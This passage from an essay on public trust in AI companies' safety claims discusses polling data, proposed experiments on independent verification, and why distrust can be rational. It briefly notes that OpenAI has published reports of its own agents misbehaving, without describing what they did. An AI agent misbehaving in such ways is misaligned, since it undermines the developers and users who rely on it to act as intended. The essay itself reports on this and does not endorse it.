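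People can also believe some of a company's claims and reject others, as Mowshowitz did with the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2. Many people have no settled view to measure. In March, 46% of Americans said they didn't know enough about who was leading AI development to say whether it represented their interests, so they are unlikely to have an opinion about a biology threshold.

Developers say both that AI is dangerous and that their own models are safe, and people who distrust developers don't usually seem to reject both claims. In September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders, so at least 47% were both worried and distrustful. They may have got their worries from someone other than the companies, or they may believe the companies' warnings but not their reassurances.

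### What happens when people hear a reassurance?

Two studies described earlier are more relevant to this question, although neither tested an AI developer's safety claim. In the *PNAS Nexus* experiment, men and women supported a company's AI plan about equally when job gains were certain, so women were about as willing as men to accept good news about AI when it was presented as certain.

In the Swedish radiation survey, however, more women than men said they would be very worried even if reassured that the radiation was harmless. Neither study varied who gave the reassurance, so they can't show whether the source matters.

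A direct test would show people the same claim about the same invented company and randomly vary who vouches for it. Some people would read that the company had tested the model itself, and others that an independent evaluator had checked the results. Everyone would then rate how likely the claim was to be true and, separately, how dangerous the model was.

If women are more sceptical of companies specifically, an independent check of a developer's safety claim should raise women's belief in the claim more than men's. If women simply see more danger in AI, the check should raise belief by about the same amount in both groups, and women should still rate the model as more dangerous than men do. If the check raised belief by 10 points among men and 20 among women, researchers would need about 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and considerably more to compare white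 men with everyone else.

A third version, in which a government agency does the checking, would also be useful. Support for independent standards is very high, but 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. In the March poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government wasn't doing enough. Government approval might therefore reassure Republicans more than Democrats in 2026, and the reverse might be true under a Democratic president.

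### Is the distrust mistaken?

Low trust would be a mistake if developers' safety claims were reliable, but the evidence is mixed. METR, an independent evaluator, said in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up research. A reader who believed the report would have underestimated how quickly more dangerous models might arrive.

Anthropic may have made an honest mistake, since the speed-up is hard to measure and a company can be wrong about its own work. But an honest mistake misleads people as much as a lie, and a company under commercial pressure has little reason to search for mistakes that make it look safer. This is a good argument for outside review, even if everyone at the company means well.

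Developers also publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI, for example, has released reports of its own agents misbehaving, which suggests that it cares about more than its image. Such admissions are more believable than reassurances because companies usually have less to gain from them. Readers who trust everything developers say, or nothing, ignore this difference.

Still, a company that admits some failures may be keeping quiet about others. It chooses what to investigate, when to publish and how to describe what it found. OpenAI's reports are evidence that it is willing to disclose some embarrassing things, but they can't show what share of the embarrassing things it has disclosed.

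Distrust can also be sensible when most safety claims are true, because relying on a false claim can do more harm than rejecting a true one. If relying on a false claim would do someone 20 times as much harm, they would do better to reject such claims whenever more than 1 in 21 is false. For someone with savings and a secure job, it might do only 4 times as much harm, and rejecting claims would make sense only if more than 1 in 5 were false.

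If both people think that 1 claim in 10 is false, the first should reject the company's claims and the second should rely on them, even though they agree about how honest the company is. A poll would record this as a difference in trust. The power explanation would account for it, because the second person is better protected and so can risk believing the company.

So differences in trust don't necessarily mean that some groups are more cynical, worse informed or more naive than others. To find out which groups judge companies more accurately, researchers could ask people how likely specific claims are to be true, then check their answers once outside evaluators have tested the claims. The 45% of Americans who have no trust at all in AI companies' leaders might do badly on this test, since some of the claims would surely turn out to be true. But people who can't check a claim themselves have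 good reason to want someone independent to do it, whether or not they trust the company.
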